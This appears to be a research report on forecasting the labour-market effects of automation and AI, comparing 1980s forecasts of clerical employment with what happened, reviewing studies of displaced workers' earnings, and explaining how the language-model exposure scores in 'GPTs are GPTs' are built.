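Some of the losses come from changes at an industry's customers. Business services, which include call centres, typing services and credit reference agencies, end up with about 120,000 fewer jobs, partly because client firms use AI to do the work themselves. Warehouses lose jobs because manufacturers waste less material and so have fewer goods to store, and because AI automates some warehouse work. IT and information services gain about 110,000 jobs, and hotels, restaurants and shops gain from higher spending.

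The balance between jobs lost and gained results largely from the assumptions. The researchers assumed productivity gains averaging 10 per cent across the economy, and GDP in the AI scenario ends up 11.3 per cent higher. Because output and output per worker rise by similar amounts, employment hardly changes. Zika and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends heavily on new products and services, and that employment would be clearly lower throughout if German firms failed to develop them. The extra demand for these products and services is also the hardest assumption to support with evidence, because nobody sells them yet.

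The count of 790,000 also omits some job losses, because the researchers divided the workforce into 41,472 combinations of industry, skill level and occupation and offset losses against gains within each one. If one call centre in Leipzig dismissed 50 agents and another in Hamburg hired 50, the count would not change.

Mönnig, Zika and colleagues write in *Artificial Intelligence*, a conference paper on the same scenario, that they have not yet made assumptions about individual occupations but plan to in a further study. Their results so far are by industry and skill level. In the long run, the scenario reduces demand most for the most highly qualified workers, whereas an earlier scenario about robots and ordinary software reduced it most for people with little training.

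### Austria's model of workers and machines

INFORGE can show what happens if productivity rises by 20 per cent, but the researchers must decide that it does. Koller, Luptacik and Nezinsky (2026), in *Impact of Automation on Employment and Productivity*, a conference presentation, try to derive the effect on jobs from the amount of automation equipment in each industry. They keep the input-output table for purchases between industries, but let each industry replace workers with machines according to a production function:

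output = ε × L^a × K^b × P^c

L is employment, K is ordinary equipment and buildings, P is automation equipment, and ε is the industry's general level of productivity. Each exponent is the percentage by which output rises when L, K or P increases by 1 per cent. The model then finds the smallest total workforce that can meet a given final demand if no industry can use another's machines.

Preliminary estimates for manufacturing as a whole, based on 18 countries between 2010 and 2019, are about 0.41 for a and 0.12 for c. With these values, an industry with 10 per cent more automation equipment would need about 3 per cent fewer workers to produce the same output. The full model also includes effects in other industries, and Koller and colleagues intend it to give the percentage change in national employment when one industry buys more automation equipment.

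They have set up the model for Austria in 2019, with the economy divided into nine sectors, but had no such percentages to report in June 2026. The method probably overstates job losses, because it holds final demand fixed and calculates the smallest workforce that could do the work. Even before any new automation, that workforce is smaller than the one Austria actually had.

The equipment data are a bigger obstacle to using the model for AI. Koller and colleagues measure automation by industrial robots, and their data record robots in the three manufacturing sectors but none in the other six, which include finance, business services and public administration. The model therefore cannot yet be used to study automation in the offices where most AI is in use.

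## Forecasts of office automation made in the 1980s

Office computers are a good test of forecasting because several groups of researchers predicted their effect on the same American workers at about the same time, using different methods. Enough time has passed to compare the predictions with what happened.

The workers were clerks, a group that ran from secretaries, typists and bookkeepers to bank tellers, postal clerks and cashiers. In 1940 just under one American worker in ten did clerical work. By 1980 it was one in five, or 19.1 million people. Nearly 80 per cent of them were women, and more than a third of all employed women worked as clerks. Hunt and Hunt (1986), in *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*, reviewed the forecasts for a National Academy of Sciences panel. They also adjusted the census counts to a consistent set of job titles:

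| Occupation | 1950 | 1970 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries | 1.01 million | 2.88 million | 4.06 million |
| Bookkeepers | 0.74 million | 1.63 million | 1.80 million |
| Typists | 0.06 million | 1.04 million | 0.80 million |
| Bank tellers | 0.07 million | 0.27 million | 0.48 million |
| All clerical workers | 6.9 million | 13.9 million | 19.1 million |

Some people in the 1960s expected the first office computers to destroy clerical jobs, but the number of those jobs kept rising. In 1982, as word processors and desktop computers were spreading, U.S. clerical employment fell for the first time in a quarter of a century. The country was also in its deepest recession since the 1930s, so it was hard to tell whether the new machines had caused the decline. Wassily Leontief, the economist who developed input-output analysis, expected machines to go on replacing people. In a 1983 newsletter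 article quoted on the economics blog Conversable Economist, he compared displaced workers with the horses that farmers replaced with tractors, but noted that workers, unlike horses, can vote.

### Four forecasts for the same workers

BLS used the method it still uses, based on industry output and staffing ratios. It forecast that the number of clerical employees would rise by 26.5 per cent, from 18.7 million in 1982 to 23.7 million in 1995. In Hunt and Hunt's breakdown of this growth, clerical jobs would have grown by 28.1 per cent if they had kept pace with total employment. Many clerks worked in industries that BLS expected to grow a little faster than average, which added 1.6 points, while lower staffing ratios subtracted 3.1. BLS therefore expected office automation, together with everything else that changes staffing, to leave about 590,000 fewer clerical jobs in 1995 than there would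 otherwise have been.

That was a small number, but it reversed a slight rise in staffing ratios for clerks. BLS also expected large differences within the group. It projected growth of 48 per cent for cashiers, 29 per cent for bank tellers and 17 per cent for bookkeepers and accounting clerks, and a fall of 11 per cent for data entry operators and 20 per cent for telephone operators at central exchanges. GAO, the US Congress's auditing agency, reported that BLS made separate assumptions about technology for some industries and occupations. But BLS did not publish its reasons for changing particular ratios.

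Leontief and Duchin ran BLS's forecast of final demand through an input-output model, changing the coefficients by hand to allow for computers, robots and electronic office equipment. Their scenarios ran to 2000. In one, no new technology arrived after 1980, and in two others computers spread slowly or quickly. All three required more workers than the country was likely to have, so a final scenario kept the fast spread of computers and scaled demand down until the jobs matched the labour force. In that scenario, total employment grew by 34 per cent between 1982 and 1995, while clerical employment fell from 18.03 million to 17.79 million. Jobs for bank tellers fell by 18 per cent, for secretaries by 7 per cent and for office machine operators by 72 per cent, while jobs for cashiers grew by 39 per cent.

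Much of Leontief and Duchin's forecast came from their assumptions about typing. They assumed that a word processor would cut typing time by 80 per cent and that 70 per cent of typists would have one by 1990. Work that had needed 100 typists would then need 100 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.7) = 44. They also assumed that 24 per cent of secretaries typed all day and that the rest typed for a fifth of their time, so typing took up about 39 per cent of secretaries' time on average. Cutting that typing time by 56 per cent would mean 22 per cent fewer secretaries for the same work, before counting further savings from linking office machines.

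Matthew Drennan, of Columbia University, made the simplest forecast. He took six industries that employed many office workers, including banking, insurance and business services. He assumed that each would grow at its average rate for 1969–79 and that the staffing changes of 1970–78 would continue. Clerks' share of the jobs in these industries had fallen from 43 to 40 per cent, and he projected that it would fall to 37 per cent in 1990. Because the industries were growing fast, he still forecast that the number of clerks would rise, from 3.1 to 4.2 million.

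David Roessner led a team of ten at Georgia Tech that made the longest-range forecast, which ran to 2000 and covered only banking and insurance. They drew up a timetable of new technologies and polled eight experts from each industry twice on its assumptions. They then described every clerical job as a mixture of six functions, such as input, processing and communications, so that the description did not depend on the machines of the day. For each group of jobs, they estimated how much working time new technology would save. Banking employed 1.1 million clerical workers in 1980 and would have needed 2 million in 2000 with the old methods. The team expected technology to save 59 per cent of the working time, leaving 824,000 jobs. They forecast that clerical employment in banking would peak around 1990 and then fall steeply.

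| Forecaster | Industries covered | Period | Clerical jobs at start | Clerical jobs at end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLS | All | 1982–95 | 18.7 million | 23.7 million | +26.5% |
| Leontief and Duchin | All | 1982–95 | 18.0 million | 17.8 million | −1.4% |
| Drennan | Six office industries | 1978–90 | 3.1 million | 4.2 million | +34% |
| Roessner | Banking and insurance | 1980–2000 | 2.0 million | 1.4 million | −31% |

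The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, declined to give a numerical forecast in *Automation of America's Offices, 1985-2000* (1985). The report identified two opposing trends, less labour for each piece of information handled and more information to handle, and called the balance between them a judgement call. It considered slower growth in office jobs the most likely result, followed perhaps by an absolute fall.

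### Hunt and Hunt's objections

Hunt and Hunt thought Leontief, Duchin and Roessner far too pessimistic, mainly because they assumed a revolution in how offices worked but no resulting change in what customers bought. Leontief and Duchin used BLS's forecast of demand, and Roessner extended past growth in a straight line. Hunt and Hunt argued that if clerical costs fell as much as forecast, banks and insurers would compete on price, sell more and invent new services. Drennan's alternative forecast, in which productivity grew half a percentage point a year faster while sales stayed the same, had the same fault. Hunt and Hunt did not estimate how much more customers would buy, so their objection gives the direction of the error but not its size.

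Leontief and Duchin also assumed that only computers would raise productivity. Their model therefore projected that farms would need 46 per cent more workers by 1995, although farms had been shedding labour for generations. Hunt and Hunt blamed the same assumption for the model's very fast growth in professional and service jobs, and thought it seriously limited the usefulness of all the occupational forecasts. It probably lowered the clerical forecast too, because Leontief and Duchin scaled output down to fit the number of workers available, and each unnecessary farm worker left fewer people to produce everything else.

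Hunt and Hunt also disputed Leontief and Duchin's assumption that word processors would increase typing only temporarily and that good managers could stop the increase. They argued that people ask for more drafts when documents are easy to revise, and that businesses had been using more information per unit of output for years. Clerical employment data from 1972 to 1982 supported their view. Of about 4 million clerical jobs added in that period, they attributed some 3 million to general economic growth, 600,000 to the growth of industries that employed many clerks, and up to 450,000 to higher staffing ratios. Staffing ratios did fall in finance, the industry with the most office machines, but growth added more than six times as many clerical jobs there as the lower ratios removed.

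Hunt and Hunt were equally doubtful about the assumed savings. The 80 per cent saving for typing came from an unsigned trade magazine article, although Leontief and Duchin also cited reports of savings of 20 to 50 per cent. A saving of 20 per cent would have left 86 typists in the example above instead of 44. An office with one secretary would still need one, however fast the typing, and firms had to pay for training, maintenance and breakdowns. Finance and insurance companies had invested heavily in equipment for 15 years, but Hunt and Hunt found no matching rise in measured productivity.

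Finally, Hunt and Hunt objected to the length of the forecasts. They argued that even ten years stretched forecasters' abilities, and that beyond this forecasters stop accounting for the ordinary obstacles to a technology. Roessner's team expected optical scanners and voice recognition to be in widespread use by 1992 and software that writes itself by 1998. Hunt and Hunt saw no reason to base policy on the promises of artificial intelligence, which laboratories had been working on since the 1950s. Roessner argued for longer forecasts because governments and schools need time to adjust, and a ten-year forecast doesn't give them much.

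Their criticism of the detail in Roessner's forecast was better supported. His team expected every kind of clerk in the two industries to need between 39 and 47 per cent of the 1980 working time by 2000, with almost no difference between receptionists and filing clerks. But between 1970 and 1978, telephone operators' share of bank jobs had fallen by 60 per cent, while computer operators' share had more than doubled.

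In their own forecast, Hunt and Hunt called an absolute decline in clerical employment "extremely unlikely" for the foreseeable future and expected growth to be average or slightly below average. They thought the number of secretaries would definitely increase, the prospects of bank tellers were unclear, and routine back-office jobs would grow much more slowly than others. They wrote that basing policy on the chance of a decline would be "sheer folly".

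### What happened to clerical employment

The government has changed its occupational categories since 1980 and now counts cashiers and counter clerks as sales workers. Without them, there were about 17.1 million clerical workers in 1980, or 17.5 per cent of employment. In its 2026 projections, BLS equates a loss of 752,100 office and administrative jobs with 4 per cent of the total, which implies about 19 million such jobs in 2025, or 11 per cent of all employment. Because BLS rounds the percentage, the true number could be from 17 to 21 million. The comparison with 1980 is also inexact because the census counts people and BLS counts jobs.

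On these figures, the United States has roughly as many clerical jobs as in 1980, or somewhat more, while total employment has grown by about three-quarters. The number of clerical jobs may have risen higher in between and then fallen. Atalay found that their share of employment dropped considerably between 2000 and 2019.

The speed of the decline in clerks' share allows a fairer comparison of the two national forecasts. The forecast figures here leave out cashiers:

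| | Clerical share at start | Clerical share at end | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLS forecast, 1982–95 | 18.7% | 18.2% | −0.2% |
| Leontief and Duchin's forecast, 1982–95 | 15.3% | 10.9% | −2.6% |
| What happened, 1980–2025 | 17.5% | about 11% | about −1% |

Leontief and Duchin were right that clerks would become a much smaller part of the workforce, but they expected the decline to be more than twice as fast as its average over the 45 years. They were wrong about the number of jobs, since even the lowest estimate for 2025 is above the 15.6 million they forecast for 1995. BLS was too optimistic judged over the whole period. Excluding cashiers, it expected 4.2 million more clerical jobs within 13 years, and the net gain over 45 years was probably nearer 2 million. Its forecast might have looked more accurate in 1995, particularly if most of the decline in share came after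 2000.

Drennan's and Roessner's numbers cover only a few industries, so they cannot be checked against either set of totals. Drennan expected clerical jobs to lag behind others, which fits the national trend. Roessner's timetable was wrong by decades, because software that writes useful software did not arrive until the 2020s.

Forecasters ranked occupations within the group more accurately than they predicted the totals, though none got the whole ranking right. Handel's figures showed that the numbers of typists and data entry keyers fell steeply between 1999 and 2018. Leontief and Duchin had put office machine operators, who then included data entry staff, at the bottom of their list, and BLS had also projected a decline in data entry. BLS correctly expected a fall in telephone operators, while Leontief and Duchin wrongly expected no change. Atalay found that BLS underestimated a later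 decline in this kind of work, the fall in communications equipment operators during the 2010s.

Leontief and Duchin's forecast of a decline for secretaries looks better than BLS's or Hunt and Hunt's forecast. In the early 1980s BLS expected the number of secretaries to grow slightly faster than total employment. By 2020 it expected secretaries and administrative assistants to be among the five large occupations shrinking fastest as a share of the workforce, along with financial clerks, a category that includes bookkeepers and bank tellers. Roessner forecast nearly uniform cuts, which gave little help in distinguishing among these workers.

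Hunt and Hunt were more accurate about total clerical employment than about the details. It has not collapsed, and their objections about demand and paperwork explain why better than the forecasts they criticised do. But its growth since 1980 has been far below average, and they were too confident about secretaries.

### The right occupation and the wrong decade

Typists are the clearest case of a forecast that came true late. Leontief and Duchin expected most of the labour saving by 1990, but the 80 per cent fall that Handel measured began from the level of 1999. A woman who started typing at 20 in 1984 was 35 in 1999 and had earned 15 years of pay. If she had left the occupation because of the forecast, she would have given up some of that pay and gained little. The forecasts named the right occupation but came too early to warn many of the people whose jobs disappeared after 1999, because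 they were still at school.

The Office of Technology Assessment gave the most useful advice. It recommended better data so that officials would notice a decline early and could respond, and it did not ask Congress to act on any forecast. It also warned that employment statistics use categories designed around old technology. For example, Hunt and Hunt pointed out that a clerk who moved from a bookkeeping machine to a desktop computer might do the same work under a new title, so the statistics would record a job loss that had not happened.

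Hunt and Hunt also advised governments to prepare in general ways, for example by training electronics technicians rather than specialists in one kind of machine. That advice is useful whenever the change arrives. But they went too far in dismissing any policy for a possible clerical decline, because typists were already declining. They reported that the number of typists fell by 23 per cent between 1970 and 1980, while the number of secretaries grew by 41 per cent.

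### Did the women lose income?

The job counts don't show whether typists lost income, and none of the four forecasts was about pay. The number of typists fell by 80 per cent in 19 years, or about 8 per cent a year. If around 3 per cent of workers retire each year, as in the earlier example of the insurer's clerks, retirement could not have accounted for most of the fall, even if employers hired no new typists. The other typists must have changed jobs, taken a new title or stopped working. Some may have earned more as administrative assistants, but a typist who lost her job at 55 may never have earned as much again.

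Some losses would not appear in a count of jobs. The Office of Technology Assessment expected office automation to help employers replace full-time staff with part-time and temporary workers, who would often have to find their own health insurance and pensions. It also found that some employers were automating the tasks that linked senior clerical jobs to junior management. Women in some industries had been able to move up this way for only about ten years. A clerk who missed a promotion for this reason would have earned less over her career, even though she kept her job and her wage.

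Leontief had feared that automation would cause mass unemployment, but he and Duchin concluded in their 1986 book that it need not do so by 2000. Conversable Economist noted in 2016 that unemployment had not risen steadily since 1982, but that inequality had increased and prospects for low-skilled workers had worsened. Those trends cover the whole workforce and have several causes, so they are weak evidence of how automation affected clerks.

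The least visible losses may be those of women who never became clerks. Hunt and Hunt described clerical work as a way into employment for young people, disadvantaged workers and people returning after years away, and as one of the most successful fields for government training schemes. A woman looking for her first office job in 2010 had far fewer typing jobs to apply for than her mother did. Her earnings record would show whether she found something better or worse, but counts of typists don't include it.

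## Whose earnings fell in past waves of automation

To find out whether the typists themselves lost income, economists have to follow the same people for years through tax, census or payroll records. They compare workers affected by a technology with similar workers who were not. The loss they report is the gap in earnings between the two groups, so a worker can lose income by this measure without ever taking a pay cut. If a worker's earnings rise by 10 per cent over a decade while similar workers' earnings rise by 15 per cent, the worker has lost about 4 per cent.

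### Matching patents to earnings records

The study covering the widest range of technologies is *Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023). It linked American Social Security earnings records for 1978 to 2016 to a household survey that recorded people's occupations, which gave about 2.8 million yearly observations of workers aged 25 to 55. The records follow people from one employer to the next, so someone who was a clerk when a technology arrived still counts as one after leaving clerical work.

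Like Webb, they measured exposure by comparing patents with job descriptions, but they covered all kinds of technology and let the measure change from year to year. They first picked out "breakthrough" patents, the tenth that scored highest on a combination of difference from earlier patents and similarity to later ones. They then used GPT-4 to classify each occupation's tasks as routine or non-routine, and it labelled about 62 per cent routine.

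To compare a patent with a set of tasks, they turned each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, by averaging numbers that stand for the meaning of each word. Words with similar meanings have similar numbers, so a patent about credit can match a task description that mentions only loans. The similarity of a patent *b* and a set of tasks *o* is:

similarity = (*b* · *o*) ÷ (|*b*| × |*o*|)

This is close to 1 when the two texts are about much the same things. Kogan and colleagues set the lowest 80 per cent of these scores to zero and rescaled the rest to run from 0 to 1. A worker's exposure to labour-saving technology in a given year is then:

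exposure = routine share of tasks × ln(1 + sum of scores for that year's breakthrough patents in the worker's industry)

In an invented example, 70 per cent of a claims clerk's tasks are routine, and the insurance industry's breakthrough patents have a total score of 3 in one year and zero in the next. The clerk's exposure is 0.7 × ln(1 + 3) = 0.97 in the first year and zero in the second. The clerk's routine task intensity would be the same in both years.

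A second measure applies the same method to non-routine tasks. Kogan and colleagues treat it as exposure to labour-augmenting technology, which helps people do their work. For example, they matched patents for automated parking payments to the routine tasks of parking attendants, and a system for estimating construction costs to the non-routine tasks of architects. One patent can count as both types, as with a process for copying DNA that was labour-augmenting for biochemists and labour-saving for laboratory technicians.

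They then compared people of the same age with similar past earnings who worked either in the same industry but a different occupation, or in the same occupation but a different industry. These are their estimates of what happened when exposure rose from the median to the 90th percentile:

| Outcome | Labour-saving technology | Labour-augmenting technology |
|---|---|---|
| Total pay in the occupation and industry, over ten years | −4.6% | +9.1%, mostly from more jobs |
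| Earnings of incumbent workers, over five years | −2.2 to −2.9% | −1.0 to −1.7% |
| Earnings of new entrants compared with similar incumbents | No clear effect | +2.4 to +4.1% |
| Incumbents who lost most | No clear pattern by age, education or relative pay | Workers over 35 and the highest paid |

For comparison, the Great Recession lowered average five-year earnings growth by 5.2 percentage points from peak to trough. Labour-saving technology reduced earnings in both factories and offices, for workers with and without degrees. The main exception was work that consists mostly of dealing with people, where neither kind of technology had much effect.

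An estimate based on average pay in the affected occupations would have put the loss at only about 0.4 per cent over five years, less than a fifth of what incumbent workers actually lost. The likely reason is that lower-paid people left these occupations, which raised average pay, as in the earlier example of the ten workers.

Losses from labour-augmenting technology are harder to forecast because some workers lose income even as their occupation grows. The best-paid 5 per cent lost 4.6 per cent of their earnings, while workers aged 25 to 35 lost nothing and those who earned less than the median for their occupation and industry lost almost nothing. Kogan and colleagues argue that the best-paid workers had been paid well for their skill with the old tools, and that newcomers arrived with the new skills. The newcomers' gains fit this explanation, but they are weaker evidence than the losses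 because they come from a small sample of people who chose to change jobs.

### A few large losses behind a small average

An average loss of 2.5 per cent could mean that everyone lost a little or that a few people lost a lot. To find out which, Kogan and colleagues estimated how many workers lost their jobs. Earnings records don't include the reason a worker left, so they counted a job as lost if the worker changed employer within five years and had earnings growth in the lowest fifth.

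About 17 per cent of all workers met this definition, and the same rise in labour-saving exposure raised that share by 1.1 percentage points, or 11 people in every 1,000. Earnings in this group typically fell by about 60 per cent. These people did badly by definition, but the extra cases account for about half of the average loss. Most exposed workers therefore lost little, and data on age, education or pay would not have helped a forecaster much in predicting which of them would be among the 11.

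These estimates leave out the gains that everyone in an industry tended to share when it produced more breakthroughs. A one-standard-deviation rise in innovation was associated with earnings about 2.5 per cent higher over five years. A worker with little direct exposure in an inventive industry could gain overall. This estimate is less secure than the others because it compares industries, which may differ in other ways.

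### Could anyone have known at the time?

Kogan and colleagues date exposure to before the earnings losses, but nobody could have calculated it at the time, because a patent counts as a breakthrough only if patents over the following five years resemble it. The patent's date is also a poor guide to when firms began using the invention.

The groups found to lose most also changed when the researchers revised their method. An earlier version of the study, *Technology-Skill Complementarity and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2021), used a single measure of exposure for all patents and found larger losses among older, less educated and highly paid workers. Once the researchers separated the two kinds of technology, age and relative pay mattered only for the labour-augmenting kind, and graduates lost slightly more from it than others did. To predict who would lose, a forecaster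 would have had to know in advance which kind of technology was coming, and many inventions are both.

In another version, *Technology, Vintage-Specific Human Capital, and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2022) tested how well anyone could predict job losses from these texts. They used a program to find the 500 most important topics in patents issued since 1976. For each topic, they multiplied how closely it related to an occupation's description by how closely it related to that year's breakthrough patents. Of the 500 results, they kept those with a statistically significant link to falling employment over the next ten years and combined them into one predictor.

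The researchers built this predictor from the same employment figures they used to test it, which gave it an unfair advantage. With 500 topics and a 5 per cent significance threshold, about 12 would appear to predict job losses by chance. Kogan and colleagues therefore regard its performance as a likely upper bound on what patent and task texts can predict. The predictor did about as well as their simple similarity measure, and the two had a correlation of more than 0.7.

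The bound is not strict, because the researchers combined the topics in a simple way and a program that analyzed the texts better might extract more from them. But if choosing topics with hindsight hardly improves the forecast, more elaborate matching of patents to tasks probably won't either. Much of what matters is not in either text. For example, a forecaster could not have learned from patents or job descriptions that Americans would sign up to do-not-call registries and put telemarketers out of work.

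Within that limit, text-based measures are still useful. In the same version of the study, employment after 1980 grew about 1.1 percentage points a year more slowly in occupations with exposure one standard deviation higher. When the researchers added routine task intensity and Webb's scores for robots and software to a similar comparison, their measure predicted job losses about as strongly as before, so it contained information that the other scores lacked.

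### The telephone company's own forecast

Telephone operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard, and automatic equipment let customers dial for themselves instead. In 1917, engineers at AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, estimated that big cities might need up to 70 to 80 per cent fewer operators once this equipment was in place. Feigenbaum and Gross (2020), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, measured what happened when cities changed over. Their main sample of 2,846 cities excludes the largest ones, and 261 of the cities in it had changed over by 1940. The number of young women working as operators fell immediately and permanently by 50 to 80 per cent.

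AT&T's forecast is one of the most accurate in the history of automation, but the company had advantages that few forecasters have. It knew exactly what the machine did, the machine did most of a local operator's work, and AT&T's own subsidiaries decided when to install it. Even so, an operator could not tell from the forecast when she would be affected. Dialling reached 32 per cent of the company's telephones by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940, and the last exchange changed over in 1978.

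Feigenbaum and Gross also traced individual operators, which is difficult because census records identify people by name and most women changed theirs when they married. They followed about 27,000 operators from one census to the next using family trees that amateur genealogists had posted online. They compared operators in cities that changed over with those in cities that did not, and matched operators with working women from the same neighbourhood who were similar in age, race, birthplace and family situation.

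Ten years later, women who had been operators in cities that had changed over were 8 percentage points less likely to be working as operators, about a third below the usual rate. Those over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Among the women still working, the typical pay of their occupation had fallen by 5 per cent, while it had risen by 8 per cent for operators elsewhere. The census did not record income until 1940, so the pay figures show what women in an occupation usually earned, not what each woman earned.

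AT&T recorded operator turnover of up to 40 per cent a year, so most of the women would have left anyway, which limited the losses. Women over 25 were more likely to have made a career of the job, and they lost the most. A forecaster might have expected them to be safer, because the company kept some experienced operators for long-distance calls.

### Swedish workers in shrinking occupations

In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022) came close to estimating how much it would have been worth to know in 1985 which occupations were going to shrink. They used the 1986 and 2018 BLS handbooks to identify occupations in which American employment had fallen by more than 25 per cent, including typists, welders and butchers. They then matched these to detailed Swedish job titles and followed 877,324 Swedes who were aged 25 to 36 in 1985.

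Edin and colleagues found that workers who started in a declining occupation earned about 5 per cent less in total between 1986 and 2013 than people of the same sex, age, education, region and initial pay. The gap was about 2 per cent when they also compared these workers with people in similar occupations and industries. Even a perfect forecast of which occupations would shrink would therefore have identified a group with a modest average loss.

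People in the lowest-paid third of their occupation lost much more, between 8 and 11 per cent. They also spent more time unemployed and in retraining. Annual losses grew during the recessions of the early 1990s and late 2000s, when it was harder to find other work.

The average loss was small partly because people often change occupation anyway. By 2013 only 29 per cent of the whole sample still had their 1985 occupation. Those who started in a declining occupation were about 11 percentage points less likely to have stayed than similar workers. Real median wages in Sweden also grew by about 1.8 per cent a year, so many of those who lost out were still better off than in 1985, though less so than they might have been. Sweden's heavy spending on retraining may have limited the losses, but Edin and colleagues report similarly modest, though less precise, estimates for the United States.

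Edin and colleagues' data also allow a check on the forecasts BLS made at the time. In its 1986–87 handbook, BLS rated each occupation's prospects in one of five categories, from "declining" to "increasing faster than average". In Sweden, employment in the occupations that Edin and colleagues class as declining fell by about a third relative to the occupations of similar workers. After they controlled for the BLS forecast, past trends, and broad occupation and industry, a gap of 18 to 26 per cent remained. So most of the decline could not be predicted even from all of this information.

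The Swedish results seem to conflict with the American finding that the best-paid workers lost most from labour-augmenting technology, but the studies cover different situations. Edin and colleagues examined shrinking occupations, where people had to find other work and the lowest earners probably had the worst alternatives. Labour-augmenting technology made occupations grow but changed the skills they needed, so people with the most valuable old skills had the most to lose. The Swedish case is closer to labour-saving technology, for which Kogan and colleagues found no strong link between relative pay and earnings losses, although lower-paid workers were somewhat more likely to lose their jobs. Differences between the two countries' labour markets, or between tracking workers for five years and for 28, may explain the rest of the discrepancy.

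### What happens after someone loses a job

Earnings usually fall sharply after a job loss and stay low for years. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, estimated that technological change accounts for 45 per cent of the fall. They used the skills employers asked for in nearly all online job advertisements to measure how much each occupation had changed.

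Suppose a firm closes, and a caretaker and a draughtsman who has always drawn by hand lose their jobs. The caretaker can look for the same job elsewhere, but employers now want draughtsmen who can use design software, so the draughtsman may have to take lower-paid work that still uses the old skills. Braxton and Taska report that their results come from people who left the occupations most exposed to technological change.

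The 45 per cent applies to people who have already lost a job, whatever the cause. A forecaster could use changes in required skills to estimate how badly a job loss would hurt someone in a given occupation, but would need other information to estimate how likely they are to lose the job.

Information on the employer may help identify who will lose income, because a score for an occupation does not separate a worker at a firm that automated from someone doing the same job at a firm that kept its old methods. James Bessen and colleagues studied workers at Dutch firms that automated and, according to Kogan and colleagues, found losses among production workers, especially older ones. In the American result for labour-saving technology, however, the youngest and oldest workers lost similar amounts. Kogan and colleagues suggest that differences between European and American labour markets may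 explain the discrepancy.

### Lower pay or fewer jobs

The same fall in demand can reduce pay in one occupation and employment in another. Michael Böhm, Ben Etheridge and Aitor Irastorza-Fadrique built a model to predict which will happen, summarised by the research institute IZA in *Understanding labor market adjustment in the age of automation* (2025). In their model, the outcome depends on how easily people move into and out of an occupation. Doctors and teachers rarely switch occupations even when pay changes a lot, while people in IT and administrative support move more readily.

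A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let *s* be the percentage by which the number of people willing to do a job falls when its pay falls by 1 per cent, and let *d* be the percentage by which employers want more workers when pay falls by 1 per cent. If demand falls by a given percentage at the old rate of pay, then approximately:

fall in pay = fall in demand ÷ (*s* + *d*)

fall in employment = *s* × fall in pay

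Suppose demand falls by 20 per cent in two invented occupations and *d* is 1 in both. In the first, where people rarely leave, *s* is 0.25, so pay falls by 16 per cent and employment by 4 per cent. In the second, where people leave easily, *s* is 3, so pay falls by 5 per cent and employment by 15 per cent.

Anyone who tested an exposure score against employment would conclude that the technology had hardly affected the first occupation, even though its workers lost far more pay. Most tests of Frey and Osborne's probabilities used employment, so they could have missed such losses.

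How much income workers lose also depends on whether they can move into another occupation. The IZA summary describes moves from laboratory technician to nurse as common and moves from manufacturing to coding as rare and costly. Automation also tends to affect similar jobs at the same time, so the occupations workers could most easily enter are often shrinking too. A score calculated separately for each occupation cannot show that a worker's best alternative is also at risk. The model projects falling wages for manufacturing workers and for accountants and auditors, but these projections have not yet been tested.

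### Places and people who are never hired

An occupation score also gives the same number to everyone with the same job title. According to Kogan and colleagues, about 58 per cent of the variation in American earnings is between people in the same industry and occupation, so any such score leaves out most of the differences in how much income people have to lose. It also does not account for where they live.

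Acemoglu and Restrepo compared local labour markets in the United States and concluded that industrial robots had greatly reduced demand for labour. In Germany, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that workers already in the exposed jobs earned more, while new entrants did worse. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels found higher productivity across 17 countries and little sign of weaker local demand for labour. Kogan and colleagues, who summarise all three studies, think institutions may explain the contrast. Robots may therefore put existing workers out of work in the United States but keep young people from being hired in Germany.

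In Germany, the people who lost out to robots had not yet entered the affected occupation, so a forecaster who ranked current workers by their exposure to robots would have warned the wrong people. A study that starts from a list of current workers cannot include those who have yet to enter. Whether losses will again fall on people at this stage has since become a question about young workers and generative AI.

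People entering the workforce do not always lose out when a job is automated, as the case of telephone operators shows. Operating was one of the most common jobs for young American women, and between 10 and 15 per cent of those born around 1900 may have done it at some point. Feigenbaum and Gross found that later groups of young women were as likely to be employed in cities that had automated their telephone exchanges as in those that had not. More of them became secretaries, typists and restaurant workers, at similar or slightly lower wages. The published version of the study, *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024), adds that some of the growth in other jobs was in new categories of work.

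This recovery depended on the place and the year. In cities that relied heavily on manufacturing, and in those where the Great Depression had weakened demand, the loss of operators' jobs seems to have outweighed the growth in other work for young women.

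## Exposure scores for language models and why they disagree

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, most existing scores were a poor guide to its effects because they had treated writing and other creative work as hard to automate. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues published new scores four months later in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. Economists were still using these scores in 2026, and most newer scores copy their method, reuse their results or try to correct them.

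### From task labels to a score

Eloundou and colleagues asked whether a language model could at least halve the time an averagely skilled worker needs for each task in O\*NET, with no loss of quality. The people and the AI model that rated the tasks chose one of four labels:

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A language model cannot halve the time, or quality would fall | Repairing equipment after an inspection |
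| E1 | A chatbot alone can halve the time | Translating a text |
| E2 | A chatbot alone cannot, but software built on top of one could | Finding answers in a company's own records |
| E3 | Only a system that also handles images can | Reading text from scanned pages |

The instructions described the technology of early 2023, when a chatbot could handle about 2,000 words at a time and had no information about the past year's events. Summarising a longer report was therefore an E2 task. Chatbots can now do this without extra software, so some tasks labelled E2 would be E1 today.

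Eloundou and colleagues treated E3 as E2 in all their calculations. An occupation's score is then:

score = share of E1 tasks + *w* × share of E2 tasks

The weight *w* is the credit the score gives to tasks that need further software. The score has three versions, with *w* set to 0, 0.5 and 1, and the reported results use 0.5 unless stated otherwise.

Suppose people in an occupation spend 40 per cent of their time on an E1 task, 30 per cent on an E2 task, 20 per cent on an E0 task and 10 per cent on another E2 task. The three scores are:

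0.4 + 0 × 0.4 = 0.4

0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6

0.4 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.8

None of these scores measures the share of the job that a machine will take over. If a chatbot halved the time for the E1 task, it would free 20 per cent of the working week. If someone also built the software for both E2 tasks, the total freed would be 40 per cent.
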